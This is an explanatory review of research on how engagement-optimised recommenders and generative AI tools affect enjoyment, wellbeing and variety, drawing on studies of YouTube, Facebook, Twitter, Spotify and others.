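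All three groups took about the same time, so an employer who chose between these ways of working by completion time would have no reason to pick the ones people liked, even though those also produced better stories. In this case nobody would have had to trade enjoyment for output, but the employer would have had to ask the writers which ways of working they enjoyed.

Variety fell even where satisfaction held up. Hosanagar and Ahn used a language model's numerical representation of each story to measure how similar it was to the others in its group. The average similarity score was 0.647 for stories written without AI, 0.710 for the outline group, 0.743 for the copilot group and 0.779 for the approval group. Yet stories in the approval group mixed more genres than unaided ones, averaging 4.07 against 3.45. One of them read alone might have seemed unusually varied, and the loss of collective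 variety showed only when the researchers compared many stories.

The evidence on satisfaction has gaps. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of writing a second story a day later, and the differences between groups in how much flexibility ratings changed could have been due to chance. Members of the approval group weren't allowed to suggest ideas, an unusually strict rule that few people would accept at home. The study also used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model. Hosanagar and Ahn expect newer models to change the results for quality and speed, but they think people will still want control over their own work. They also concede that approving a machine's output may be fine for routine tasks that nobody enjoys.

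AI can make an activity more enjoyable when it helps people do the thing themselves. In a randomised trial with dental students, *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, the group with AI support rated its enjoyment at 4.78, against 3.98 for the control group, which is a large difference by the usual standards. It also reported less anger. The AI helped these students learn a difficult skill but didn't perform it for them. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, also cites earlier reviews that link ChatGPT to better motivation and feelings among students. But enjoying a lesson doesn't show that students will enjoy the work once a machine can do it for them.

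### Eight months in one company

Experiments like these are good at showing cause, because researchers randomly assign who gets the counter or the chatbot, but they are much less good at showing what happens over years. Etkin's longest experiment lasted a day, and the students had 105 minutes for each story. People may stop looking at a pedometer after a week, in which case the harm would fade. But value capture probably takes months, so a ten-minute experiment could miss its worst effects.

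Experiments also fix what people do, while in everyday life people can rearrange their time. Someone who is bored by approving AI-written emails may still be better off overall if she finishes work at four and goes swimming. A study of the emails alone would measure her boredom but not her enjoyment of the swim.

At one American technology company, generative AI mostly didn't free up employees' time. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the company's roughly 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for Berkeley's business school, that she also conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees with access to generative AI worked faster and for more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them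 to. They took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and some kept several AI agents running while they did something else.

Ye was most surprised that people gave different accounts of the same work. They described momentum and a feeling that they could do more when they talked about prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. A researcher who asked only how each task felt would have heard mostly good reports, and could have missed that the tasks had filled the breaks between them, because rest, like variety, can't be seen in any single task.

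The study covers one company and had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the strain came from the tools and how much from an ambitious workplace. It was also about effort more than enjoyment. But Ye describes a plausible way for things to get worse. People do extra work because it is exciting, their output rises, and managers and colleagues come to treat the higher output as normal.

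Ye and Ranganathan suggest that companies protect some time for uninterrupted work and for talking to colleagues, hold back AI updates that aren't urgent, and build in short pauses before big decisions. Employees could try some of this on their own, but once the higher output is standard, they are in the café owner's position, so the pauses would probably have to be company policy.

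## Social and video feeds: time spent against enjoyment

An employer can ask a few hundred writers which way of working they enjoy, but a company that runs a feed for perhaps billions of people relies on engagement instead and has to decide which behaviour to count. YouTube and Facebook have both changed what they count and publicly explained why. Each new objective fixed a fault in the old one but missed something else.

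### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In *On YouTube’s recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, describes what went wrong when the site optimised for clicks. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match picks a video whose thumbnail seems to show them, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. She clicks on more videos like it before she reaches the footage. YouTube counted each of those disappointing clicks as a success. By 2011 it had learned that people often clicked on a video without really watching it.

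A click comes before the viewer has seen anything, so it mostly measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail. In September 2012 YouTube (2012) told video creators that it now focused on watch time, the time viewers spend watching. Its software favoured suggestions likely to lengthen the viewer's whole session, including whatever they watched next. YouTube stated its assumption openly: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it treats what people choose as evidence of what they want. The company also had a commercial motive, since longer viewing meant more revenue. Its viewers watched over four billion hours a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day.

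Views immediately fell by 20%, while the time people spent watching rose. YouTube soon began using watch time to rank search results too. Some video makers had been shortening their videos so more people would finish them, and others had been padding theirs to increase watch time. The company warned that neither tactic would work reliably, since a comedy sketch that drags on will drive viewers away.

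Watch time doesn't show whether someone enjoyed an evening of videos or regrets it, though it can help distinguish footage of a match from a video of someone discussing it in their bedroom. Goodrow admits on YouTube's blog that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then, YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time", but hadn't settled how it would work.

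By 2021 YouTube was asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted the time they spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if they gave it four or five. Most people don't fill in surveys, so engineers trained a model on the answers to predict how everybody else would have rated each video, and kept some answers back to check its predictions. A chatbot's reward model works in a similar way. Ratings are a better guide to enjoyment than watch time because they at least record viewers' own opinions. But YouTube doesn't rely on ratings alone. It would prefer not to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if a viewer would be very satisfied with it.

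### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's News Feed used to rank posts by signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In January 2018 the company announced that it would also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and rank those higher. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, wrote that the aim was for people to connect more with each other and spend less time consuming media in isolation. Professionally made video had been spreading through the feed, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited research suggesting that watching it passively was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but find that time more valuable.

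Three years later the *Wall Street Journal* obtained a large set of internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company had a second reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and ordinary people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook.

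To measure its success, the company used a points system for what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. The company then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, an insult that provoked ten angry replies would have earned 300 points, compared with 100 for a wedding photograph that drew 100 likes and nothing else.

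Publishers and politicians noticed the effects of Facebook's change. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed post mocking white people, which received 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled to reach anyone. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. In John and colleagues' account of proxy failure, the parties were agents that had found a way to improve the proxy without serving the goal.

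Some of the intended benefits appeared. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and the fall in comments slowed. Time on the site declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse. Unlike the old ranking, the new one took account of whether people were in contact with anyone they cared about, but it didn't consider whether that contact was pleasant.

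These surveys are the most direct evidence about enjoyment in the documents, but Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for how many users were dissatisfied. Much of the other evidence concerns politics, and some of the complaints came from interested parties such as BuzzFeed, whose traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that political divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, Facebook accepted that users would spend less time on the site, for reasons that were at least partly good, and seems to have given many people a feed they liked less. This suggests that maximising time is not the only problem with feeds.

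### A user with two selves

A platform can fail its users in this way even without a profit motive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do. The paper compares it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away, in which case refilling it could make things worse.

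In their model each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it can predict how the impulsive self will behave once it is open. Four quantities determine what happens:

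- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

A visit has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of it. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The second part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the reflective self gets nothing from it and has given up the alternative. Adding the two parts together gives

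expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self keeps the app closed and both quantities are zero.

Suppose each video is worth 2, the alternative is worth 1, and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five videos on average. The platform then makes its videos more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched per visit | Net value to the user |
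|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the average visit from six videos to nine, a 50% gain in engagement, but cuts the visit's value to the user by three quarters. At p = 5/6, or about 0.83, visits are as long as they can be and are worth nothing to her. If the platform raises p any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why people sometimes go "cold turkey" after using a site heavily, and why their departure would baffle the platform's operators, who had seen only rising engagement.

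Longer visits can also be better for the user. If the platform had left p at zero and made videos that stayed interesting for longer, so that q rose from 0.8 to 8/9, the user would also have watched nine videos on average, but the visit would have been worth nine to her. You can't tell from the length of a visit which of these has happened.

Moreish content, which grips the impulsive self, may also be better content. Suppose each video's value rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The net value of a visit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero just below p = 0.9. Up to p = 0.5, a platform that maximises engagement benefits its users. Beyond that, increasing engagement lowers the net value of a visit, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

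A platform could learn more by checking whether people come back, since in this model nobody returns to an app that makes them worse off. But it would learn only whether the net value is positive. The user in the table returns at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

This is a theoretical argument, and its definition of value is open to dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones and give the impulsive self's pleasure no weight. Someone who laughs at silly clips for an hour and disapproves of herself afterwards is worse off by their measure, though she may have enjoyed the hour. The model also does not show how moreish real feeds are, or how much of that moreishness comes with better content.

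### What Twitter's ranking picked out

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 about the tweets an algorithm chose for them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked each person how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

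People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows furious commentators will see furious tweets however Twitter sorts them. The researchers compared each person's ranked timeline with the most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, which let them measure what the ranking added.

The ranked tweets made people feel more of every emotion in the survey. Anger rose most, by 0.27 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much answers normally vary, and researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 small.) Anxiety and happiness each rose by 0.12, and sadness by 0.09. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise but the other three emotions to fall, reasoning that companies test their algorithms for whether users come back.

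People wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about it. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking tweets made people spend more time on the site than showing them in chronological order.

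The ranking found things people liked, but only by a small margin. For political tweets, its choices moved away from what people said they wanted. This fits the two-selves account but doesn't prove it, because people may understate how much they enjoy arguments when a researcher asks. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also answered questions about each of about twenty tweets, whereas people scrolling normally can skip the dull ones.

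### Paying people to leave

The audit covered a single sitting. To study how feeds affect people over weeks, researchers have paid some users to stop.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in 2018 and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. The people who named less than $102, about 61%, were randomly assigned either to receive $102 to deactivate or to carry on as usual. Deactivating freed an average of 60 minutes a day. Those who deactivated reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other websites and apps.

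People who closed their accounts became slightly happier and more satisfied with life, and slightly less depressed and anxious. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile if well-being follows a bell curve. The rise is 25–40% of the typical effect of psychological interventions such as therapy and self-help, which seems a lot for closing an account. However, brief text-message surveys during the four weeks showed no significant difference. People who closed their accounts also knew less about the news.

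A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others were offered $25 to stay off it for just the first week, so that everyone knew they were in a study about deactivation. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

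Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested (p = 0.14). For comparison, the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook seemed to have a larger effect on people over 35, and leaving Instagram on women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance.

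Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, concluded that the study found little evidence that social media hurts its users. It also noted that eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta, which owns both apps. The terms of the collaboration gave the academics the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication. Reason's reading is fair for the average user. Earlier correlational studies had suggested much larger harms than these experiments found.

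A small average effect doesn't settle how feeds affect enjoyment, though. Among participants in the 2020 study who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared one app with another. If many of the alternatives also ranked their content by engagement, it would reveal little about the harm they have in common. Deactivation also removes useful features, such as birthday photographs and local groups, along with the ranking algorithm. Losing those features could offset the benefit of escaping a harmful algorithm, making the average effect look small.

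Even so, the 2018 experiment is a problem for Facebook's theory that interaction is what makes the site good for people. Allcott and colleagues found little evidence that Facebook was more beneficial for those who regularly commented on friends' posts than for those who just scrolled.

### Why would anyone want paying to stop?

The case for the feeds rests more on what people do than on surveys. People open these apps every day without being forced to. In the 2018 experiment, after the sample was adjusted to resemble Facebook's American users, half wanted at least $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the average was $180. Multiplying that average by 172 million users would make a month of Facebook worth $31 billion to Americans. After four weeks without it, the amount people wanted for staying off another four weeks fell by at most 14%. If they used Facebook only out of habit, one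 might expect the amount to fall further after a month away.

Yet about 80% of those who left agreed that leaving had been good for them. Several weeks afterwards, they used the Facebook app for about 11 minutes (22%) less per day than the other group. Allcott and colleagues don't claim to know whether the surveys or the prices are the better guide to people's welfare.

People can demand a high price to give up a social media account for a reason that has little to do with enjoyment. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions about TikTok or Instagram. The first was how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The second was how much they would need if all participating students at their university were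 being asked to deactivate too. The third was whether they would want to be paid, or would themselves pay, to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own. The students had reason to answer truthfully because the researchers had promised to carry out the mass deactivation if two thirds of a university's students signed up.

| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
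| Payment wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others are asked to leave too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave the app by themselves, but would have paid $28 for it to disappear from their university for a month. By this measure, 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the app existed. Students without an account would have paid more to be rid of the apps, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

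The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people staring at their phones, and students wanted the navigation apps to go on existing. The figures come from a 2023 draft that covers college students, who may have more to lose socially than other people. Its main analysis leaves out participants who failed attention checks or regretted their choices, though including them doesn't change the findings. The version Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 has the same main result, that the apps appear to benefit users by the standard measure but to harm them once the disadvantage of being left out is counted.

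The students are in much the same position as the *Call of Duty* players with grenades. Each student is better off using TikTok if the others do, but many would prefer that nobody used it. This weakens the argument that people return because they enjoy it, since some return to avoid being left out. Better ranking would not solve this problem, because a student who left alone would still miss the jokes at lunch even if TikTok chose videos that its users valued on reflection. The problem can also arise without a recommender. In related surveys, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without those brands.

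A company has little reason to free people from such a trap. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, it may even gain by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Their example is the iPhone, which shows texts from other phones in green bubbles that teenagers are said to dread. Any rule would have to come from outside, like the one that binds both cafés. Allcott and colleagues note that policymakers have responded to the debate over social media and mental health with legislation and legal action.

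### Changing the feed

The simplest remedy is to stop ranking by engagement and show recent posts from the accounts people follow. Twitter let its users choose this, and its own experiments found that people spent less time on the site when tweets were in chronological order. But in the audit by Milli and colleagues, users said they wanted to see the recent tweets only slightly less than the ranked ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they preferred the recent political tweets to the ranked political ones.

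A more ambitious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, scoring each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious. Because the researchers chose the tweets by stated preference, the selection was bound to do better on that measure, but the improvement in mood was a real finding.

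The drawback was that the new selection contained less political hostility almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The researchers reduced this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which cut the hostility without showing people more of their own side. They had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, and about half of those had come from the engagement ranking. Nobody scrolled through the new feed, so how much it would reduce engagement is unknown.

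Survey answers are also scarce compared with clicks, so some researchers have looked for behaviour that might reveal the reflective self. Milli and colleagues mention a proposal by Agarwal and others to judge recommendations by when people return to a platform, because deciding to open an app is likely to involve more thought than deciding to watch one more clip. This signal fits the two-selves model, but the college students show its weakness, since people who return because they are afraid of missing out would look satisfied.

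Companies have also kept their objective but limited particular kinds of content. YouTube noticed in 2015 that sensational tabloid videos were appearing on its homepage and began to demote them. It says watch time then rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. If so, the change improved the homepage without reducing viewing, and short-run watch time had been a poor guide even to long-run watch time. In 2019 the company also demoted what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories, and Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure mostly confirms that the software worked as intended, and doesn't show whether viewers enjoyed the replacements more.

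Facebook faced a harder choice, because the proposed fix seemed likely to reduce engagement. Its ranking boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share as the posts passed down a long chain of reshares. When staff reduced this boost for civic and health information in 2020, less false content spread. They proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Hagey and Horwitz report, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if it meant a material loss of MSI. Facebook had introduced that measure for its users' well-being, and it was now a reason not to fix their feeds. But in August 2021 the company announced wider tests of a ranking that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

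Users can do some of this themselves. YouTube lets them remove recommendations that don't interest them, choose topics, and clear or pause their watch history. These controls serve users' reflective preferences, but users have to remember them when their impulse is to watch the next video. A break from social media may make people more willing to try such tools. In the 2018 experiment, those who had spent four weeks off Facebook were more likely than the others to click on an email about tools for limiting social media use.

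Platforms can also make it easier to stop by turning off autoplay or enforcing breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the effect of such features depends on the content. If switching off autoplay lowered p from 0.8 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the average visit would shrink from nine videos to six, and its value to the user would rise from 1 to 4. The company would record a one-third drop in engagement. But an enforced break after six videos would merely annoy a user who had nine good ones to watch, and a company that knows only how long people stay can't tell her from a user who would welcome the break.

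## Music streaming: what recommendation does to variety

Music streaming companies can't measure enjoyment any better than YouTube or Facebook can, but they can measure variety. They record every song each listener plays and can compute how different those songs are. Researchers can therefore check directly how variety changes when a recommender is optimised to increase plays.

### Measuring how varied someone's listening is

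The variety in someone's listening depends on how different the songs are, as well as how many there are. Someone who plays two Beatles songs hears less variety than someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) uses playlists to measure how similar songs are, because people tend to put similar songs on the same playlist. A machine-learning program used more than 850 million playlists to give every song a position in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear together lie close to each other.

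They then gave each listener a generalist-specialist score, or GS-score. If a listener plays song j a total of wⱼ times, and sⱼ is the song's position, the centre of their listening is

μ = Σwⱼsⱼ / Σwⱼ

and the score is the average closeness of their plays to that centre:

GS = Σwⱼcos(sⱼ, μ) / Σwⱼ

The cosine is 1 when the song and the centre lie in the same direction from the origin and 0 when their directions are at right angles, so a high score means little variety.

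In a two-dimensional example, a folk song is at (1, 0), a country song at (0.8, 0.6) and a techno track at (0, 1). A listener who plays each once has a centre at about (0.6, 0.53). The songs' cosines with that centre are 0.75, 1.00 and 0.66, which average to a score of 0.80. Replacing the techno track with a second folk song, at (0.96, 0.28), raises the score to 0.97, though the listener still plays three different songs. If the listener instead plays the original folk song eight times and the country and techno tracks once each, the score is 0.89.

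### Recommended songs and self-chosen songs

Anderson and colleagues applied the score to over 100 million people's listening in July 2019. They compared songs that people had looked up themselves, or played from their own or other users' playlists, with songs that Spotify had chosen for them. For the vast majority of people, Spotify's choices were less varied.

This doesn't show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. People may put on an automatic radio station when they want more of the same, and search when they want a change. Spotify's selection also included playlists by human editors, which can affect listening differently. In *Follow the guides*, Louail and Roth (2021) studied a year of listening by about 9,000 users of Deezer, a French streaming service, and found that recommendations had no single effect. Among people who relied on algorithms, algorithmic recommendations led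 to more repetitive listening and editors' recommendations led to less.

An experiment by Anderson and colleagues helps explain why a recommender might favour similar songs. For a week, they varied how Spotify ranked the songs in seven popular playlists for 540,000 users of its free service. One method put the most popular songs first, and another put first the songs most similar to what the user usually played. The second method produced 26% more streams than the first among users with narrow tastes and 10% more among users with broad tastes. A system that learns to increase streams will therefore tend to pick songs similar to those the listener already plays.

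Optimising for a better proxy than streams may not preserve variety. In *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021), Hansen and colleagues tested recommenders optimised for user satisfaction, and these also lost variety as they gained satisfaction.

### The podcast experiment

In April 2019, Spotify wanted more of its music listeners to try podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week test on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For a randomly chosen group, a neural network picked the ten based mainly on each user's music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

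Personal recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.90%. Holtz and colleagues measured individual variety with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of someone's listening falls into one category and rises as it spreads more evenly over several. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.51% lower in the group with personal recommendations. Differences between listeners were 5.96% greater in that group, so people were less likely to be hearing the same kind of podcast as everyone else.

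The fall in individual variety is less certain than the other two results. Personal recommendations led 36% more people to play a podcast, so the 11.51% fall comes from comparing partly different groups of people. If the calculation includes everyone, with an entropy of zero for those who played nothing, individual variety rose by 21.16% because more people listened. Holtz and colleagues tried to isolate the people who would have listened whichever shelf they saw, and estimated that their variety fell too, but this estimate relies on statistical assumptions about who those people were.

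People who listened only because of the personal recommendations also played only about 1.5 podcasts each, so their measured variety could depend on how many category labels a single show had. The effects shrank quickly after the test ended, and some disappeared. The experiment is good evidence that personalisation can narrow what people pick from a shelf, though only weak evidence that it changes their tastes.

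### How individual and collective variety can move apart

Popularity charts steer people towards the same few shows. Suppose four people each split their time between the two most popular podcasts, A and B. A recommender then finds each of them a personal favourite, so that one listens only to A, one only to B, one only to C and one only to D. The group now listens to four podcasts instead of two, although each person listens to only one.

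If everyone listens for the same amount of time, the entropy of the group's combined listening equals the average individual entropy plus a term for how much each person's listening differs from the group's. In the example, the combined entropy rises from 0.69, all from variety within each person's listening, to 1.39, all from differences between people. Collective variety rises whenever the differences between people grow by more than individual variety falls.

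Recommendations can also have the opposite effect, raising each person's variety while lowering the group's. Holtz and colleagues describe four people who each know a different item until a recommender leads them all to the same two. Lee and Hosanagar found roughly this pattern in sales in an earlier experiment. Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to different algorithms, settings and measures. The effect probably also depends on what the recommender replaces, since personal picks are likely to make people's listening differ more if the alternative is a chart.

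People's music listening can also become more alike just because each person listens to more music, since larger sets overlap more by chance. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people who joined Spotify listened to a larger set of music, but that their listening became less similar after allowing for this effect.

### What newer studies show

The Spotify studies use data from 2018 and 2019, and recommenders have changed since. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users. Better recommendations increased total viewing and moved it from the biggest hits towards a larger number of moderately popular titles, but had little effect on the most obscure ones. All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the result agrees with Holtz and colleagues'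 finding that personalisation can increase collective variety.

Streaming as a whole also seems to broaden what individuals consume. Coavoux and Aussant (2025) compared otherwise similar people in a 2018 French survey and found that those who used streaming platforms had more varied tastes. An earlier version of the study, *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, puts the difference at 1.2 genres for television shows but only 0.2 for music. But a subscription gives people a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, so the catalogue may explain the difference.

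A population's listening can also become more varied while its regional differences shrink. The University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify’s AI ‘killing’ Australian music?* describes a February 2025 study of 2.27 million tracks and 5,000 Spotify playlists from seven English-speaking countries. AI-made playlists for Australians were less likely than editors' playlists to include regionally specific music, and AI playlists in every country closely resembled those in the United States. The study didn't measure how much of the music on these playlists people heard.

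The most detailed recent evidence on individual listening comes from YouTube Music. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the app's ranking model trains continuously on the last four weeks of what users saw and played. People often play familiar songs, so the model ranks those songs highly, which leads to more plays and still higher rankings. The engineers tested six ways of breaking this loop on the app's homepage, each with millions of daily visitors. The table shows four of them, and a dash means there was no statistically significant change.

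| Change to the system | Plays of music new to the listener | Variety of artists | Repetition on the homepage | Plays of releases from the past week | Overall engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a bonus for recent releases | – | – | −0.32% | – | −0.28% |
| Correct for position on the screen | +4.70% | +0.79% | −0.53% | −3.39% | – |
| Add a bonus for items the model is unsure about | – | −0.95% | −0.94% | +3.30% | – |
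| Give uncertain items more weight in training | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.23% | – | −0.40% |

The bonus for recent releases was the simplest idea. It showed people more new music for the first few days, but they weren't clicking on it, so other parts of the system lowered its ranking again. Correcting for an item's position on the page worked better. Items at the top get more clicks partly because they are at the top, and a model that ignores this will overrate them. Accounting for position during training led people to play more unfamiliar music, with no measurable loss of engagement.

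So at least some of the variety was lost because the model counted the effect of a good position as a preference. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a test in which engineers added a generative model that suggested podcasts outside people's habits. Over 21 days, streams of shows new to the listener rose by 14.3%, and neither overall engagement nor satisfaction fell. The trade-off that Holtz and colleagues found therefore depends on how engineers build the recommender, though the YouTube Music results show that a gain in one kind of variety can come with a loss in another.

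### Music made by AI

Recommenders can now also suggest AI-generated songs. Deezer said in September 2025 that it was receiving over 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 28% of all new deliveries. Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer launches ‘Flow Tuner’ to give users more control over algorithmic playlists* gives a later figure of over 60,000 a day.

The number of songs can grow without adding variety. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) compared AI-generated tracks in regional genres with real ones. In five of the six genres examined, tracks from the generator Mureka were closer to pop and rock than the real tracks were. The same was true of another generator, Suno, for opera and ghazal, a form of sung poetry.

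So far, this has probably had little effect on what Deezer's users hear, because the company keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. *Dream machine* (2026) also cites Deezer's finding that up to 85% of the streams these tracks received in 2025 were fraudulent, so many of the apparent listeners were bots. Other companies may choose differently. According to the industry analyst Cirisano, Spotify has told investors that it is moving from recommendation into "an era of generation".

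### Is the commercial reason enough?

If varied listeners stay longer, a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to protect variety even if its recommender's objective doesn't include it. Anderson and colleagues found that variety was strongly linked to both staying subscribed to Spotify and moving from its free service to a paid one. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening were 30 percentage points more likely than the average subscriber to have left a year later, compared with 5 points for those with the broadest. Among the most active users of the free service, the broadest listeners became paying subscribers at a rate 38 points above average, compared with only 3 points above for the narrowest.

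Companies measure variety, and some report it alongside engagement. *Climber-Pilot* (2026) describes a recommender at the Chinese service NetEase Cloud Music that raised the variety of genres and languages it showed very active users by over 2%. But a company can track variety for years without training its recommender to protect it.

Commercial reasons are enough to protect variety when losing it drives customers away and the company can tell. Anderson and colleagues point out that their figures don't establish that varied listening keeps people subscribed, since keen music lovers may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. Ranganathan and colleagues say that their two-week tests were too short to show whether discovery keeps people subscribed. A longer test at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, described in *ConAlign* (2026), found that a change which increased variety also increased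 the number of daily users, but only by 0.069%, or about seven people in 10,000. A company with far fewer users might never detect an effect this small.

Streaming companies have less commercial reason to protect collective variety. A subscriber in Melbourne is unlikely to cancel because people in Manchester have the same playlist, even if local musicians lose their audience. A company may even gain when listeners have little in common. In MIDiA Research's *The music industry's personalisation paradox*, Cirisano argues that when listening is scattered, people become more attached to the platform than to any artist, although she thinks pursuing this advantage is short-sighted.

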